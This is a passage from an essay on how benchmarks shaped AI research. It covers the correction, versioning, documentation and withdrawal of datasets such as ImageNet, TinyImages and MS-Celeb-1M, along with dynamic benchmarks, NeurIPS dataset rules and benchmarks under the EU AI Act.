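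### What would count as evidence

The effect of benchmarks on AI is hard to isolate because no comparable field did without them. AI before 1987 is a poor comparison because its researchers had much slower computers and far less data. Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge than basic science, in which researchers choose their own questions.

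Klinger and colleagues' study of 110,000 AI papers, which Lotfi and colleagues cite, found that the variety of topics had stopped growing and that companies' research was less varied than universities'. The study supports the claim that the field has narrowed, but it does not show that benchmarks were the cause. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of computing, the role of industry and agreement on methods that work all contributed.

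A better test would compare parts of AI that adopted benchmarks at different times. If benchmarks cause narrowing, variety should have fallen earlier in speech and language research than in areas that adopted them later. The test would have to separate this effect from that of large datasets and graphics processors, which reached many areas at about the same time.

Conferences could also run an experiment. Lotfi and colleagues suggest ranking papers separately for novelty and benchmark performance, accepting the best from each list, and choosing partly at random between papers of nearly equal merit. Their aim is to protect unusual ideas, but the random choices would also produce evidence. Researchers could follow these nearly equal papers for ten years and compare those accepted with those rejected. If the rejected ideas were just as likely to survive, rejection would seem to do less harm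 than critics of benchmarking assume.

### Tasks with answers that can be checked

Concentrating on neural networks has not halted progress, and by late 2026 some of the pessimism about scaling looks mistaken. François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that larger models had been bringing diminishing returns for years and that researchers would eventually have to explore new directions. Models have since improved greatly, including on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to a test that Chollet designed. In December 2026 Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026) reports.

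Nobody knows what other methods would have achieved with the same investment, so this doesn't show that the concentration was the best choice. It also can't be credited simply to scaling, because current models are not just larger than those of 2021. They can also work through a problem at length before answering and use software tools along the way.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Narayanan is also one of Lotfi's co-authors, so the two papers are not fully independent.

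Mathematical proofs are among the most verifiable results, since a computer program can check every step. Deciding which research is worth doing is much more open-ended. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang (November 2026) tried three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

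One would expect this gap if benchmarks had narrowed the field's aims as well as its methods, because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can score. Kyunghyun Cho, another researcher questioned by Goldblum and colleagues, had already complained in 2023 that the field concentrated on problems whose answers were easy to check. Cho pointed out that these problems also have the most data and allow the quickest experiments.

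But the gap might exist even without leaderboards. A computer can check large numbers of attempted proofs and use the results to train a model, whereas it can take years to find out whether a research proposal was good. Anyone trying to build a machine with good judgement would face this difficulty, whatever their method. A greater variety of methods might still help, but none of these critics names a neglected one that handles open-ended work better than neural networks do.

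## Attempts to correct, replace and retire datasets

Denton and colleagues want people to be able to challenge and change a dataset, not just learn how its makers built it. In practice, this depends on who controls the files and how much other work relies on them. A dataset's makers can quickly replace the copy on their own website, but they cannot change the copies other people have downloaded, the models already trained on it, or the scores in published papers.

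### Filtering ImageNet's people

ImageNet's makers have tried to correct their own dataset. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which Li, Deng and Russakovsky co-wrote, describes their review of the dataset's 2,832 categories of people. In 2009 the team had dropped every noun that WordNet's definition marked as offensive, but WordNet had left some slurs unmarked. For the review, 12 graduate students from four countries read the category names and flagged any that were offensive or that could cause offence when applied to someone, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation.

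The students flagged 1,593 categories containing 600,040 pictures. The team decided that only 158 of the other 1,239 categories described something a picture can show. A picture cannot show whether someone is a philanthropist, for example.

The corrected version came out in early 2021 with about a million fewer pictures. Luccioni and Crawford found many remaining problems. Because a picture could belong to several categories, 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories remained under other labels, and some that had been labelled "cover girl" were now labelled only "G-string". The surviving categories include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. All the pictures under "rapper" show Black men. The students had judged the words, not the pictures, so "sleeper" passed even though it includes people photographed asleep on trains without their knowledge.

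ImageNet's makers could fix some of this by searching for the deleted pictures under other labels. But Luccioni and Crawford mainly object to sorting people into kinds by their appearance at all, and no filter can resolve that objection. Yang and colleagues concede part of the point. They write that "safe" means only that a category's name is inoffensive, and that inferring the category from a picture may still be impossible or unethical.

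The correction also reached few users. Of the 65 pretrained models that Luccioni and Crawford checked, 24 were trained on the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offers but other sites do. Another 38 were trained on versions that Google or Microsoft had made for themselves. The 65 models share only 14 basic designs, though, so they represent fewer than 65 separate decisions.

ImageNet's makers had also filtered the part of the dataset that was easiest to change. They did not filter the contest subset, which most published scores depend on and which has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. In 2022 they produced a version of the subset with blurred faces, after finding 562,626 faces in its 1.4 million pictures. Blurring reduced models' accuracy only slightly, but they published the blurred version alongside the original instead of replacing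 it.

### Correct data or comparable scores

Correcting a test makes old scores hard to compare with new ones, which is a good reason to keep the original. Suppose a test of 1,000 pictures has 30 wrong labels, and an old model with a published score of 88% identified all 30 of those pictures correctly. Those answers were marked wrong, so the model would score 91% on the corrected test. A new model that scores 90% on the corrected test looks two points better than the old one but is actually one point worse. To find this out, someone has to rerun the old model or rescore its saved answers, and often neither is available.

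The same problem arises when people change a dataset by accident. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how several versions of the Iris table came into wide use. In one, the 90th flower has a petal length of 5 centimetres instead of 4. Another has wrong measurements for the 35th and 38th flowers. Many published results on Iris may therefore not be comparable, especially since the table has only 150 flowers and misclassifying one changes a score on the whole table by two-thirds of a percentage point.

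Some corrections are easy to adopt. Researchers test programs that predict credit risk on a German bank's records of its borrowers, but the documentation mixed up the meanings of several codes, listing tenants as homeowners, for instance. The statistician Ulrike Groemping tracked down the early papers on the data and donated a corrected version to the UCI repository in 2019. Correcting the codes' meanings does not change a classifier's accuracy, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why the program rejected a borrower. Researchers have nonetheless widely used the uncorrected 1994 version.

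In other cases the old scores are not worth preserving. The BUPA liver dataset is meant for predicting how much a person drinks from blood test results. Its last column only separates training rows from test rows, but many highly cited papers treated it as the answer to predict. Their scores can be compared with one another, but they don't measure how well a program predicts drinking from blood tests.

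Longjohn and colleagues recommend giving a dataset a new version number whenever a file changes. This lets researchers keep the old version for old comparisons and use the new one for new work. Version numbers don't give researchers a reason to switch, however, and those who want to compare their results with already published scores will still prefer the old version.

### Datasheets and dataset cards

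Documentation avoids this conflict because it leaves the data unchanged. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The makers use it to explain why they built the dataset, how they collected and labelled its contents, and which uses it suits. According to Longjohn and colleagues, researchers who later wrote datasheets for well-known older datasets found warning signs that could have exposed problems sooner.

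Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, provides a template for a similar document called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. They found that 58.2% had a card, but nearly half of the cards were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text.

The documented datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads, so that figure overstates the problem for most users. Many of the undocumented datasets may be private experiments that nobody else needs. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86% had every section of the template filled in.

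However, the section on social impact, biases and limitations took up only 2.1% of the text in those 100 cards, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70%. Length is a crude measure, because listing a dataset's columns takes more space than stating a warning. But Longjohn and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 100 papers introducing computer vision datasets, which found similar gaps. More than a third of the papers did not describe the people who labelled the data, and only 7.8% reported their demographics. Dataset makers tend to document what a programmer needs to load the files, and much less of the information that Denton and colleagues want.

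Even a complete dataset card does not let readers change the dataset. Longjohn and colleagues therefore want each dataset to list a contact who has agreed to answer questions and deal with problems.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

The makers of TinyImages withdrew it in 2020 and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They said they could not clean the dataset, which had 80 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels. People often cannot tell what such a small picture shows. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports more than 1,700 citations of the paper describing the dataset.

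Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared six datasets that their makers had fully or partly removed, and found a request that users delete their copies only for TinyImages. Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, its collection of celebrity photographs, in April 2019. It gave no reason on the website, but told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over". Within two months of the deletion, somebody had uploaded a copy to a file-sharing site.

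In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) measured how much researchers kept using two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. DukeMTMC was surveillance video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, recorded without the consent of the people in it. Duke's researchers took it down in 2019 after journalists reported on it. Peng and colleagues read a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or its derivatives. In this sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times, counting derivatives, which suggests about 270 and 365 uses across all the citing papers from that year.

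The true numbers may be higher, because Peng and colleagues did not know of every derivative. But some of the papers from 2020 probably reported work that began before the withdrawals, and the makers had not clearly told anyone to stop using the datasets. The counts are good evidence that researchers kept using these datasets after they were withdrawn, but much weaker evidence that they knowingly defied the withdrawals.

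In 2020, researchers mostly used DukeMTMC through derivatives. Peng and colleagues could not find the original dataset anywhere, but two datasets containing its images were still available. One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images of people cropped from the video. Researchers use it to test whether a program can recognise the same person on different cameras, and they used it much more often than the original.

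Models can also remain available after their training datasets are withdrawn. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on GitHub that offered models pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available after the withdrawal. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with the dataset, but just three of the projects passed that restriction on. A company could therefore use a model trained on the photographs without downloading any of them. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. That may reflect a real decline, but the search method differed from that of Peng and colleagues and may have missed some projects.

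When a dataset is withdrawn, it isn't always clear whether datasets derived from it should be withdrawn too. Luccioni and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small collections drawn from TinyImages, remain in use. The reasons for withdrawing TinyImages hardly apply to CIFAR-10, because its ten categories are animals and vehicles and its 60,000 pictures are few enough for people to check. CIFAR-100 is a harder case because it includes categories such as "man" and "girl". Withdrawing either would disrupt many published comparisons.

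Conferences can do more than a dataset's makers to enforce its withdrawal, because researchers need to publish. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, says authors should use withdrawn datasets only to audit or criticise them, and refers authors to a list of such datasets. Kellenberger's *About Datasets*, a help page for conference authors, is more lenient. It accepts that someone may need a withdrawn dataset "if fair comparison is impossible in any other way", provided they justify it in detail. Many authors could make this argument for a dataset that has become a standard, so the exception protects the datasets that are hardest to retire.

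Withdrawing a dataset can also hide a problem instead of solving it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a huge collection of captioned web pictures, argues that closing a dataset after such an audit is often "a step backwards". Large companies have similar collections that outsiders cannot inspect, and the practices that produced the dataset continue. This is a stronger argument for keeping a dataset available to auditors than for letting everyone keep training models on it.

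Luccioni and colleagues propose that dataset makers publish a report on each withdrawal, with the reasons, a timetable and a way to appeal, and that someone keep a central list of withdrawals. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* points out that makers have withdrawn prominent datasets with no way to notify the people who had downloaded them.

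### Benchmarks that keep changing

Benchmark makers can also replace a fixed test with a dynamic benchmark, which grows in rounds. In each round, researchers train a model on the current dataset, people look for examples the model gets wrong, and the organisers add those examples for the next round. The organisers hope this will produce more varied tests and keep models improving when a fixed test would have become saturated.

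Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how far such a process is certain to go. They call the dataset in round t Dₜ and the model that researchers fit to it hₜ. The next dataset is:

Dₜ₊₁ = an equal mix of D₀ and the mistakes of h₀, h₁, …, hₜ

The analysis assumes that people find all of a model's mistakes, and that researchers can always fit a model whose error on the current dataset is at most ε. At the end, each answer is the majority vote of the models.

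If researchers could fit every model perfectly, no model would repeat an earlier one's mistake. At most one of the first three models would then be wrong on any example, so after three rounds their majority vote would always be correct. With imperfect models, three rounds reduce the error to roughly ε², as long as the first dataset is similar enough to the real task. If ε is 10%, the error is around 1%, give or take a constant factor.

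After that, progress can stop. Once the dataset is a mix of ten equal parts, a model can get one part entirely wrong and still have an error of only 10%, so researchers can meet their target with a model that has lost what it learned in an earlier round. Shirali and colleagues prove that changing the proportions of the mix does not guarantee further progress, however many rounds follow.

Wrong labels add to the difficulty of building new datasets from a model's failures. Suppose a model gets 10 of 1,000 examples wrong and correctly answers another 30 that have wrong labels. It will appear to fail on 40 examples, but three-quarters of those will be labelling errors. As the model improves, labelling errors make up a growing share of the new material.

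The proof concerns the worst case, and real projects may do better. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) had paid workers write 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds. The workers found the model harder to fool as it was updated, and its performance levelled off only towards the last round. The study also had other workers check the labels and discarded examples on which they disagreed, which should have limited the build-up of wrong labels.

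Shirali and colleagues propose getting past the limit by running several dynamic benchmarks, combining the resulting models, and using their remaining mistakes to start another benchmark. This lowers the guaranteed error to about ε³, or around 0.1% in the example, but it takes many more rounds and much more coordination. Shirali and colleagues doubt that adding further layers would be practical.

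The design of a dynamic benchmark also prevents direct comparison of scores across rounds, because each round uses a different test. Longjohn and colleagues accept this limitation for datasets that need to reflect changes in the world. A test for self-driving cars, for instance, should include new kinds of vehicle as they appear on the roads.

### Repositories and conference rules

Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to take on much of this work. Repositories could check datasets before release, collect complaints, record each version and keep a page for every withdrawn dataset explaining why it was withdrawn. The group is at the University of California, Irvine, home of the UCI repository, so they are drawing on their experience as curators but also arguing for the importance of their own work. The operators of some general repositories, such as Zenodo, see their role as storing files,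 not reviewing them.

A repository also has to stay online for its warnings to be seen. Longjohn and colleagues praised the Papers With Code page for TinyImages, which warned visitors that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". Meta closed the site the following year, and researchers lost a convenient place to see the warning.

NeurIPS has gone further than most by making care for a dataset a condition of publication. In 2021 it set up a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, and in 2025 it required authors to put new datasets on a lasting public site and describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. NeurIPS reports that the track received 1,995 submissions that year. More than 80% of the accepted papers used one of four large hosting sites. Hardly anyone filled in Croissant's optional fields for matters such as biases and sensitive content.

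NeurIPS made a set of responsible AI metadata fields compulsory for 2026, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines require authors to describe the dataset's limitations and biases, how it was collected and labelled, and what evidence there is for its construct validity. Submissions that omit these fields may be rejected.

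Authors must also list the datasets they built theirs from. If they do so accurately, people will be able to trace derivatives automatically instead of by reading papers, as Peng and colleagues had to. The other fields depend more on authors' willingness to criticise their own work just before reviewers judge it. Reviewers may not notice omissions, since 11% of respondents to the 2025 survey had not looked at the datasets themselves.

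These rules apply to new submissions, so they do little about ImageNet and other datasets that were already standard. They also give the power to object mainly to reviewers before publication, not to people who later find themselves in a dataset.

### Benchmarks in European law

The European Union's AI Act could give some benchmarks legal weight. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps to choose job applicants, must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and state that level in the instructions. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and these rules now take effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

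The Act uses benchmarks to help identify general-purpose models with systemic risks. Eriksson and colleagues note that the first two drafts of the accompanying code of practice named benchmarks as an example of best-in-class evaluation for these models. An official board and a panel of scientists should help develop such tests.

Benchmarks must meet a higher standard for legal use than for research. Hardt defends benchmarks mainly because they rank models reliably, even when the scores do not carry over to new data. But a company that must state how accurate its hiring software is needs a score that holds for real applicants, not just a ranking above a competitor's software.

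The law could make datasets easier to contest, because public bodies would have a duty to maintain the tests and people affected by the tests would know whom to approach. It could also make them harder to correct. If a model passes the old version of a test and fails the corrected one, its developer has a financial reason to defend the old version, and regulators have to decide which result counts.

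Recital 74 of the EU AI Act draws on the laws covering measuring instruments such as shop scales. Inspectors can check a scale against a standard kilogram, but they have no such standard for hiring software, because employers and applicants may disagree about who the right candidate was.
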